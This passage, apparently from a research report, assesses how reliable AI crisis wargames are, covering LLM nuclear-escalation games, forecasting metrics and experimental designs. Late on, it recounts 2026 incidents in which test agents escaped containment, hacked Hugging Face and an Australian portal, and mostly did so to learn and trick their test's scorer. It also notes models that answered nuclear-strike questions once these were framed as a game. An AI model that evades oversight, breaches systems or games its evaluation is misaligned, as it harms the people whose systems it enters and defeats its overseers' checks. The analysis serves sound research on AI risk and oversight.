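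It is less clear that raising players' estimates makes those estimates less accurate. People may start out underestimating the probability of unfamiliar events because they don't think of the ways such events could happen. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed this in 1978 with diagrams of reasons why a car might not start. When they removed three of the main groups of causes, people should have given about 47% of the probability to "all other problems". They gave it about 14%, and experienced mechanics made the same mistake.

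Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters may have done the same thing. At least one group was wrong, but their answers don't show which. The Polish story may have inflated one group's estimate, or the people given only the question may have failed to think of Poland and estimated too low. Intelligence Rising's designers, whose estimates of AI progress proved too slow, seem to have made the second mistake.

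An exercise that raises players' estimates of a risk can make them more or less accurate, depending on where they started. Suppose the true probability of some AI accident is 5%, and an exercise doubles everybody's estimate. An official who began at 2% moves to 4%, closer to the truth, while a colleague who began at 10% moves to 20%, further from it. Nothing in the exercise shows whose estimate needed raising. Organisers can reduce the upward push by having players also work through a version in which the crisis fizzles out. Edward Hirt and Keith Markman found in 1995 that people made less lopsided predictions after explaining a second plausible outcome as well as the first.

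### Faulty equipment and careless play

Some wrong lessons come from ordinary mistakes. Rubel gives the example of a computer display that puts a Red unit far from its true position, so that Blue plans for a threat that isn't there. Real commanders also receive false reports, but Rubel would excuse the error as "fog of war" only if the designers had deliberately included such failures. Real confusion has particular causes, such as poor reconnaissance, and coping with a software fault doesn't teach a player to deal with them.

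Players can also spoil the result by not trying. Umpires sometimes forbid Red a sensible move because it would prevent the situation the sponsor wants to examine. Rubel reports that Red's players may then lose interest and make decisions they would never have made otherwise. Other players "fight the scenario", objecting to its story or its forces to have an excuse if they lose. An AI expert who insists that the fictional system could never escape its data centre may be doing this. She may also be right, so the facilitator should record the objection even if he asks her to play on.

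Similar results from several games can be misleading as well. Rubel imagines two naval games in which the same type of ship keeps sinking. In the first, the umpires are studying the ship and assess its defences closely. In the second, they are studying how commanders handle reports, so the sinkings provide little evidence about the ship. AI exercises could mislead in the same way if agents survived a shutdown in two scenarios, but in one of them only because the script needed them for the second turn.

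Rubel proposes a remedy from Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian military theorist, who studied campaigns by establishing the facts, tracing each effect to its causes and then judging the means commanders used. Applying this method to a game means identifying the player decisions and umpire rulings that together produced each important event. This takes time, and it works only if somebody recorded the rulings.

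*Wargame Pathologies* (Weuve, Perla and colleagues, 2004) offers a way to look for faults before a wargame is played. The team started by recalling games that had gone wrong, but found that this approach had no theoretical basis. They then divided a wargame into ten elements, including its objectives, database, participants, infrastructure and audience, and asked how each could fail. This makes dull but serious problems harder to overlook, though designers can still miss a false belief they all share.

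### Sponsors and senior players

Weuve and colleagues call a game healthy if it meets its objectives, provided a game can realistically meet them. A pathology is anything that prevents this. By this definition, a game designed to win support for a new doctrine could be healthy even if the doctrine is bad. They recognise that a healthy game can have harmful side effects and tell designers and sponsors to watch for them, but a sponsor who wanted support and got it has little reason to look.

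Stephen Downes-Martin, one of Weuve's co-authors, returned to this problem in *Your Boss, Players, and Sponsor*, a 2014 article in the Naval War College's journal. He argued that a game designer's boss, the players and the sponsor can all distort a wargame, even unintentionally. The sponsor may choose a question that permits only one answer. The boss may want to please the sponsor, and players may protect the interests of their own organisations. He was writing as a practitioner, so the article is better evidence of how such pressure works than of how often it changes a result.

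The sponsor of an AI exercise might be a charity that wants officials to take the risk more seriously, or a company that wants them not to intervene. Either could influence the script months before anyone plays, and that is much harder to see than a senior officer overruling the dice. Publishing the sponsor's objectives in advance would help, as would publishing a log of every change the sponsor requested. An independent adjudicator would also help, but only if the script leaves some outcomes open.

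If the head of a department announces at the start that disconnecting a data centre is unthinkable, her staff may never propose it. The organisers can prevent this by collecting written recommendations before the discussion, or by having her speak last. But if the same people would sit in the real meeting, their deference is realistic. It spoils a game meant to collect ideas, but it is useful evidence in a game meant to examine how that department makes decisions, as long as nobody reports the result as a considered judgment that the data centre should stay connected.

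### Imagined stakes and unfamiliar leaders

Players also decide differently when their decisions have no real consequences. Rubel points out that a game has a last move, so players don't need to save ships or political goodwill for later. In an AI exercise, a team that deploys a risky system in the final turn doesn't have to deal with what happens afterward.

Large imaginary stakes don't seem to make people as cautious as real ones. In an experiment published in 2002, Charles Holt and Susan Laury had people choose between safer and riskier lotteries. When they multiplied the prizes by 20 or more and paid them in cash, people became noticeably more cautious, but multiplying imaginary prizes by the same amount had no such effect. Critics objected that the order of the choices could have affected the results, but Holt and Laury found the same pattern after removing the order effect. Losing money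 in a laboratory is very different from losing a city, but players probably can't imagine the stakes of a nuclear war well enough to be as cautious as they would be in a real one. Organisers can reduce the last-move problem by not announcing when the game will end. They can't do much about the lack of real stakes, so they should be cautious about any finding that depends on players' boldness.

A player who represents a foreign leader also has to guess how that leader thinks, which even professionals find hard. On 19 September 1962, an American intelligence estimate judged it unlikely that the Soviet Union would station nuclear missiles in Cuba, partly because doing so would break with Soviet practice. The first missiles had arrived a few days earlier. Sherman Kent, who led the office that produced the estimate, later argued that the real misjudgment had been the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev's.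 The missiles did not serve Khrushchev well, which supports Kent's argument, but an analyst still needs to anticipate an opponent's mistakes.

An articulate role-player can leave the other players thinking they have learned something about China, even if the role-player knows far less than Kent's analysts did. Organisers could recruit people who have dealt with the government concerned and have two of them independently write down what it would do. If the two disagree, the other players at least learn that the answer is uncertain.

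### AI systems as players

Organisers who have trouble finding good players can now use large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play each other as leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to an all-out nuclear attack.

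At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 20 of the 21 games (95%). The exception appears to be GPT-5.2 playing itself. In 76% of the games, a side threatened nuclear strikes on the other's cities or went further. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession.

The 95% figure spread widely. The Heritage Foundation's *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, from a conservative American think tank, cites it just before concluding that governments cannot let a computer decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The conclusion is sensible, but the figure supports it poorly, partly because it is the share of games that included a nuclear strike, not the share of decisions to launch one. An average game had about 16 turns and therefore about 31 choices by the two sides. If every choice had only a 10% chance of being a nuclear strike, the proportion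 of games with at least one would be 1 − 0.9^31, or about 96%. This is only an illustration, because choices within a game aren't independent, but it shows how easily a modest strike rate per decision can lead to a strike in nearly every game.

The rules also favoured escalation. After each turn, territory shifted towards the side that had escalated further, and a large enough lead won the game. Threats against cities counted for less until somebody had used a tactical weapon. Random accidents could only make an action more extreme, so an accident could turn a nuclear threat into a limited nuclear strike, the next step up. In one scenario, the instructions included the words "Success requires decisive nuclear action". Semafor's *AI chatbots show hawkish tendencies in war simulations* (2026) said that the findings could not be extrapolated to the real world because the scenarios were so extreme.

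One of Payne's conclusions is circular in the same way as the survival rate from the die. GPT-5.2 usually showed restraint in games without a deadline, and it lost all four of those games against the other models. Payne writes that this confirms the prediction of realist international relations theory that rivals will exploit a restrained state. But under these rules a restrained player was bound to lose territory if its opponent escalated, so the losses show that the scoring worked as designed.

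The differences between the models are harder to attribute to the rules, because all three played under the same ones. With a deadline, GPT-5.2 won six of its eight games against the others and used tactical nuclear weapons in every game. Payne reasonably warns that a model that seems restrained in one setting may not be in another. He also acknowledges that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so he cannot fully separate their effects. He adds that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in all the findings. He has published the program and the results, so others can change the scoring and see how the results change.

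*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a small test of whether a game's design causes escalation. League and Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, gave AI players a border dispute between two nuclear-armed countries and let them set their own aims. The countries avoided war but carried out nuclear demonstrations. In the second version, one of the countries, Red, received new tactical nuclear weapons, and both again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third, League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

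League and Dawson suggest that the objective may matter more than the model's disposition. But they ran each version only a few times. If a game had an even chance of turning nuclear, three peaceful runs in a row would still happen one time in eight. Their game also differed from Payne's because players wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a list, and they say they don't know which difference mattered. They propose a few hundred runs with one unchanging model, varying the objective and the move format separately.

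Another possible cause is the models' training texts, which Panda and Reddie (2026) blame in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* because writers on nuclear strategy have paid far more attention to threats than to accepting defeat. Neither Payne's games nor League and Dawson's can separate the effects of those texts from the effects of the rules. They also can't show how human leaders would behave, since no human played in either. Panda and Reddie regard games between AI models as a source of data about models, not people, which seems right unless somebody shows that models and people behave alike.

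Larger tests confirm that small changes in a question can change the answer. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, collected about 380,000 answers from eight models to questions about nuclear policy. In crisis scenarios, the models recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 8% to 23% of their answers, depending on the model. When the researchers asked a model the same question five times, shuffling the order of the options, it gave the same answer every time for only 43% of the prompts. Seven of the eight models recommended nuclear options most often when the country they were advising was North Korea, even though the rest of the scenario was identical. That might be good strategic advice or a caricature of North Korea, and Jensen and colleagues say they cannot tell which from their design.

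A model's responses can also depend on the language of the prompt and on whether the exercise is presented as a game. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a game about a fictional resource in which only the language of the prompt varied. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they had to reason in Japanese instead of English. Several models also refused to answer a direct question about launching a strike but took part once the researcher presented it as a move in an academic game.

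### Practising against an AI player

A trainee who practises against a language model may learn to beat that model. If it never makes concessions, as in Payne's games, she may conclude that offering a rival a way out is pointless. Another model could teach her the opposite, so her view of diplomacy could depend on which software the exercise uses. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025), an account of wargames run with the CIA, reports that Mistral 7B, a small model, often leaned towards negotiation even when assigned a different personality.

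More practice won't correct a model's bias, which League and Dawson compare to a butcher's thumb on the scale. Weighing the same steak a hundred times gives a very precise wrong answer. Human opponents have biases too, but these usually differ from person to person. In Napoleonic games that League and Dawson ran, the AI playing France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier. Someone training against it could prepare the perfect defence and learn nothing about judging an opponent's intentions.

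AI players do make it easy to vary a rival's outlook, as Rubel recommends, because an organiser can change their instructions and run the game again within minutes. If a trainee's plan works against only one kind of rival, she has found a weakness in it. Models trained on similar texts may share faults, so using several companies' models and an occasional human opponent would give her more protection.

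Organisers can also use a language model as the umpire, which creates different problems. *Thumb on the scale* (2026) reviews research showing that AI systems that grade written answers tend to favour longer answers, answers in certain positions on the page, and text they wrote themselves. A team in a crisis exercise might therefore learn that long plans succeed. If the same model plays the adversary and judges the results, it may also favour the moves it wrote for the adversary. An organiser can check for some of this by resubmitting the plans in a different order or at a different length, which would be awkward to ask of a human umpire.

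A panel of models from different developers can reduce the bias. But *Thumb on the scale* also cites the finding that agreement between judges does not establish validity. Three AI umpires may all rule that the escaped agents would ignore a shutdown because all three were trained on the same fiction about escaped AI.

### Becoming surer without becoming more accurate

In 1965, the psychologist Stuart Oskamp published an experiment in which 32 people, including eight practising clinical psychologists, read about a real patient in four stages. After each stage they answered the same 25 multiple-choice questions about his behaviour and attitudes, and estimated how many they had got right. Someone guessing at random would have scored 20%. From the first stage to the last, their accuracy rose from 26% to 28%, while their estimates of it rose from 33% to 53%.

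Their confidence apparently grew because each stage let them build a fuller and more coherent picture of the patient, whether or not the picture was right. Players in an exercise are in much the same position, because each briefing adds detail to the story. By the second turn they can explain the crisis fluently and predict what the facilitator is likely to do next. They can easily mistake this familiarity with the scenario for an understanding of AI.

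In most jobs, mistakes eventually correct misplaced confidence. American weather forecasters, for example, see the next day whether it rained, and it does rain on about 70% of the days when they forecast a 70% chance. A player who forecasts how an AI crisis would unfold has no real outcome to check the forecast against. The facilitator's rulings may even reinforce her misplaced confidence, because her plans will succeed if she has guessed how the facilitator thinks.

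Agreement among players doesn't solve this, because they have all heard the same story, and neither does advice from an AI assistant with the same briefing. In an April 2025 game described by Brennan and colleagues, six people worked with AI assistants that mixed real facts with plausible details about fictional countries. Everyone who answered the survey afterwards agreed that their assistant "seemed accurate". (Only four people can have answered, because one result is given as three quarters of respondents.) Brennan and colleagues do not report checking whether the assistants were accurate. In the chat logs, only one player, who had much more experience with such systems than the others, asked an assistant for its sources and reasoning.

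## How could an AI exercise be tested?

Researchers can test particular claims about an exercise, such as that it improves players' forecasts or helps officials act faster, even though nobody can stage a real AI crisis. Some of these tests are inexpensive. A satisfaction survey isn't enough, because it can't show whether the exercise made players more accurate or only more confident.

### Scoring players' forecasts

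Organisers could have players write down probabilities for real events before and after an exercise. One question might be whether, by the end of 2027, any government will report that an AI agent entered one of its systems and that the agent's developer took more than 30 days to tell the government. The question needs a date and precise wording so that someone who knows nothing about the exercise can settle it.

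A common way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950:

*(probability − outcome)²*

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. On average, forecasters score best by stating the probabilities they believe, without exaggerating or hedging.

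Suppose an official answers the question above with a probability of 30% before the exercise and 60% after it. Her score improves from 0.7² = 0.49 to 0.4² = 0.16 if the event happens, and worsens from 0.3² = 0.09 to 0.6² = 0.36 if it doesn't. One question isn't enough to assess her judgment, because she could have raised her estimate for a bad reason and been lucky. Organisers would need to average scores over dozens of questions and compare the players with similar officials who answered on the same days but didn't play. Without that comparison, they couldn't tell whether the players' scores changed because of the exercise or because of news they had read.

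Forecasts about the game's next turn are less useful, because a player can score well by working out how the facilitator thinks.

The method is weakest for rare events, which most AI exercises are about. Suppose each accident in a set has a true probability of 5%. One forecaster gives each accident 5% and another gives each 1%, which is a serious error for anyone planning precautions. On average, their Brier scores differ by only 0.0016. Researchers would need more than 900 independent questions to have an 80% chance of telling the two forecasters apart, and there are too few independent AI disasters for that.

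### Invented worlds with known rules

Computer games can supply many examples of rare events. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, used the strategy game Civilization V in this way in a programme called FOCUS. Participants studied a simulated history and judged how it would have gone if one country had acted differently. Researchers can check such a judgment by returning to an earlier turn, changing the country's decision and letting the game run on, which is impossible with real history.

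These "what if" judgments matter because debriefs contain many of them. When players conclude that they should have isolated the data centres in the first turn, they are claiming that the crisis would then have gone better. IARPA's *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)*, the original description of the programme, says there is little evidence that the lessons organisations draw from experience are usually right. Those lessons come from real events, where people at least know what happened, and lessons from an invented AI crisis have less evidence to support them.

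In a later summary, IARPA said that hundreds of people made predictions about complex simulations and that the programme helped analysts answer such questions correctly. Neither description gives accuracy figures or reports whether people who judged the game well also judged real questions well. Widmer (2021) reports on a similar competition in which small teams analysed simulated games. Pooling several estimates from each member produced the best team answers and worked better than giving more weight to members who had performed well. An exercise organiser could easily copy this method, but the result doesn't show whether skill at judging games carries over to real questions.

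The closest evidence on carry-over comes from AI models. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) gave models a report on a game of Freeciv, a free relative of Civilization, at turn 60 and asked them to forecast, for example, how many cities a country would have later. The models read the reports almost perfectly, but their forecasts got worse the further ahead they looked. Nine models averaged a Brier score of 0.205 for events 30 turns ahead. For events 150 turns ahead they averaged 0.287, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time.

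Among 30 models, those that did better in Freeciv also tended to do better on a benchmark of real-world questions, with a rank correlation of 0.43 (1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship). This is encouraging, but the Freeciv scores were about equally correlated with a general index of AI capability, so more capable models may simply do better at both. Lee and colleagues also tried their questions on ten people, who did about as well as if they had given every possible answer equal probability. The researchers treat this pilot only as a check that people can take the test.

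None of this shows that practice in an invented world improves anyone's judgment of the real one. A direct test, which would cost far less than most wargames, would randomly assign people to practise in the game or spend the time on something else, then score both groups on questions about the real world.

An AI exercise could borrow the method by running its crisis in software with fixed rules hidden from the players. After the debrief, the organisers could rerun the crisis with each recommended change and count how many of the players' lessons were right in that simulated world. Players who did well would have shown a useful ability to learn from experience in an unfamiliar system, but their lessons would still come from rules that somebody invented. Lee and colleagues add that the rival countries in their version of Freeciv follow fixed rules, so skill at forecasting them may not transfer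 to human opponents who adapt.

### Repeated games with random assignment

Researchers can also use exercises to study what changes people's decisions. In 2018, Andrew Reddie and colleagues argued in the journal *Science* for wargames designed as experiments. Their example was SIGNAL, short for Strategic Interaction Game between Nuclear Armed Lands, in which three players each govern a fictional country. People can play it online, so the researchers can collect data from many more games than they could in person. They can also vary the weapons available, for example by including lower-yield nuclear weapons in only some games. If they assign players to the versions at random and one version produces clearly more nuclear strikes, the difference in weapons is probably the reason.

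When a game has a large number of players, they usually lack expertise, because most people who play an online game have never advised a President. Erik Lin-Greenberg, Reid Pauly and Jacquelyn Schneider discussed this kind of trade-off in a 2022 article on wargames as a research method in international relations. A game can make experienced people argue in a group under pressure, which a questionnaire cannot do. But experienced people are hard to recruit, and every group argues differently.

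One of Lin-Greenberg's own experiments randomly assigned groups to learn that a rival had shot down either a crewed aircraft or a drone. The groups that lost a drone responded less forcefully. Because the scenarios were otherwise the same, the absence of a crew probably caused the restraint. The comparison is sound within the game, but it doesn't show that a real government would behave the same way.

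Five months after Lin-Greenberg described these results in January 2019, Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone. President Trump called off a planned strike on Iran and said it would have made a big difference if someone had been aboard the drone. This is a better match than most of the famous ones because the results came first and Trump mentioned the factor that the experiment had varied. But it is only one event, and Trump said he cancelled the strike because of the number of Iranians it would have killed.

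Few games include even a sound internal comparison. In War on the Rocks, League and Dawson write that most of the self-described analytic wargames they reviewed had too few control runs or did not properly test whether their results could be due to chance. They blame the cost of human players. They also note that players tend to act when a real government might wait.

It is easy to estimate how many people a test of an AI exercise would need. Researchers could, for example, run the Robot Insurgency scenario with two sets of groups and tell only one set at the start that a rogue AI is responsible for the attack. Suppose that half of all groups would recommend asking China for help when they don't know who attacked, and that 80% would when they know it was a rogue AI. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large, researchers would need about 39 groups in each set, or 78 games.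 At the minimum of ten players a game, that is 780 people. By comparison, RAND reports on 26 games held between June 2025 and February 2026, across five scenarios.

Even 78 games would not show whether a government could identify a rogue AI so quickly. Researchers can check a game about a historical battle against the known outcome, but Rohrer warns that even a match wouldn't confirm every simplification in the game.

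### A transfer experiment for officials

Researchers can test whether exercises make officials better at parts of their jobs without knowing how a superhuman AI would behave. They could adapt the design that Povenmire and Roscoe used with student pilots, and randomly assign officials to no exercise, one session or several sessions. The officials who get no exercise should attend a briefing of similar length, because otherwise any advantage for the others might come from having spent some hours thinking about AI.

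Some months later, every official would face an unannounced drill, written by somebody who had not seen the exercises. The drill would use the agency's real contact lists and legal powers. An official might receive a message that a commercial AI agent has entered a hospital's records system, with an hour to respond. Graders would work from recordings without knowing who had trained, and would look for things that have a checkable answer:

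- how long she took to reach someone at the AI company who could stop the agent
- whether the order she drafted was within her agency's powers
- whether she told the other agencies that the emergency plan names
- whether she passed on a guess about the attacker as if it were established

Graders should ignore whether the fictional agent survived the shutdown, because the drill's writers decided that. If graders rewarded officials for predicting the outcome, the study would measure how closely two sets of scriptwriters agreed.

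The number of officials required depends on the size of the effect that researchers hope to detect. For a comparison of two groups, the usual approximation is:

*officials in each group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ (effect size)²*

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% when there is no real effect, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. Detecting a medium effect of 0.5 requires about 63 officials in each group, or 64 after a small correction, so three groups would need 192. All four runs of the Robot Insurgency game together included only 17 current or former officials. The difference between one session and several is probably smaller than the difference between some training and none. If that difference is only 0.2, each group would need almost 400 officials.

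Those figures assume that graders score officials individually, but people usually handle a crisis in teams. If five officials do the drill together and receive one score, the study needs 64 teams in each group and 960 people altogether.

A single government may not have that many people in relevant posts. The senior ones are busy and change jobs, and some would refuse to have their performance graded. Officials who did not play might hear about the exercise from colleagues. An unannounced drill also takes people away from real work, and someone could mistake it for a real emergency, so a few people in each agency would have to know about it in advance and be able to stop it.

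Researchers could reduce some of these difficulties by recruiting mid-level staff, who are more numerous and often make the first telephone calls anyway, and by combining results from several countries. Agencies that dislike leaving anyone out could give every official the exercise eventually, as long as the order was random. Testing everyone before the training also helps. If scores on that test correlate at 0.6 with scores on the final drill, researchers can adjust for them and need about 41 people in each group instead of 64. But the early test would warn people that a drill was coming, and might itself teach them something.

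A positive result would be far better evidence than any AI exercise has now, but it would still show transfer only to another simulation, as in the motion studies in which pilots took their final test in a simulator. The telephone numbers and the law would be real, so an official who learned to use them correctly in the drill would probably do so in a real emergency too. The drill couldn't show whether she would make good decisions about an AI system whose behaviour nobody understood. A negative result wouldn't rule out other benefits, because an exercise might help people ask better questions without making them any faster on the telephone.

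### Checking exercises against the incidents of 2026

AI exercises have produced lists of the problems that incidents involving AI agents would cause, and researchers can compare those lists with what happened in two later incidents. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A month earlier, another OpenAI agent had entered an Australian government portal containing statistics from Medicare, the public health insurance programme.

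OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 gives a timeline of the Hugging Face attack. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. An alert on 27 June led responders to similar activity, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal system and took it offline. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had reached the internet through a different weakness. The agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

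When Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, the company did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer worried that the attack had affected its data. The two companies connected their investigations only on 20 July, when they found they were looking at the same stolen credentials. OpenAI told the public a day later.

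Players in RAND's Robot Insurgency games identified attribution as a central problem. Smith and colleagues published that finding on 22 October 2025, before the attack, so they can't have fitted it to what happened. Players also expected the government to need information from the owners of the affected networks. In July, identifying the source did require records from both companies.

The match is less close in other respects. The players needed to know who was responsible because they were choosing between confronting China and asking for its help, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that any government faced that choice. The players also feared that an effective response to rogue agents might be nearly impossible. OpenAI's first attempt at containment failed within days, but the agents were running on its own computers, and by 23 July it reported that it had shut down all work involving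 the main family of models.

Smith and colleagues list seven key issues from their games. Besides attribution, players worried about follow-up attacks, which would have been a sensible concern in July. Three other issues were shutting down robots and other physical systems, unplugging vulnerable infrastructure, and the economic side effects of emergency measures. The attack on Hugging Face was too small to raise any of these three at a national level, so it isn't evidence for or against their importance.

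Players had also wanted to understand a rogue AI's motives, because the agents in the scenario would not communicate. In the real incident, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, obtained about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), about 700 agents joined the attack, most commonly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. The two groups' agreement with OpenAI excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and internal investigation, so OpenAI is the main source on how quickly it noticed the problem and told others.

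The Australian incident is a better check on notification, because the government had to release almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. The dates in the table come from *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, Information Age's account of those documents.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
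| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the weakness and take the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute are told | 92 |

OpenAI emailed an address that the agency provides for tips from the public. The AI Safety Institute learned of the breach only after someone in the minister's office thought to ask whether the agency had involved the institute.

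The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had already organised two exercises on almost exactly this problem with companies and foreign partners. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* says they were meant to improve how companies and governments share information about AI security incidents. OpenAI took part in the first, in June 2024. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) reports that this exercise helped CISA and the companies find out whom to contact at each other's organisations. The exercises led to a playbook, but CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook Fact Sheet* (2025) describes the information sharing as voluntary.

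The dates seem to give only limited support to the conclusion that the exercises foresaw the problem and failed to fix it. Up to 54 of the 92 days passed before OpenAI recorded the breach, and the government hadn't noticed it either. In Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese says that the investigation will examine why. A better contact list could not have shortened that period, though it might have saved most of the last nine days. The 29 days in between depended on when OpenAI chose to tell the agency, which has more to do with rules and incentives than with knowing whom to call. An exercise that introduced OpenAI to officials in Washington also had no particular reason to improve its contacts in Canberra.

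Comparisons like these can mislead because the person making them already knows what happened and can choose dates that match. In the Robot Insurgency scenario, for instance, one week passes between the attack and the discovery that AI agents were behind it. In July, seven days passed between the end of the intrusion and OpenAI's discovery of the link. But the interval is nine days if counted from the start of the intrusion, and five if counted from Hugging Face's announcement to OpenAI's.

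Broad findings are even easier to match to real events. Victims of cyberattacks often struggle to work out who was responsible, so an ordinary cybersecurity exercise without AI would probably have produced the same match.

A fairer check would begin with a list of every problem named in exercise reports published before July 2026, including the ones that never arose. Researchers would turn each into a yes-or-no question, such as "Did the victim learn who was responsible within a week of detecting the attack?" They would mix in problems suggested by cybersecurity specialists who had never played an AI exercise. Judges who didn't know each problem's source would compare the list with the record and note any important problems the list had missed. If the exercises did no better than the specialists, the organisers couldn't claim special foresight.

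This procedure comes late for the 2026 incidents, because whoever writes the questions will have read the news. Organisers can avoid this problem for future incidents by having players write their forecasts now. Players could give a probability that the next developer whose agent breaks into a government system will tell that government within seven days. Organisers could then deposit the answers with an independent party and calculate the Brier scores once the dates are known.
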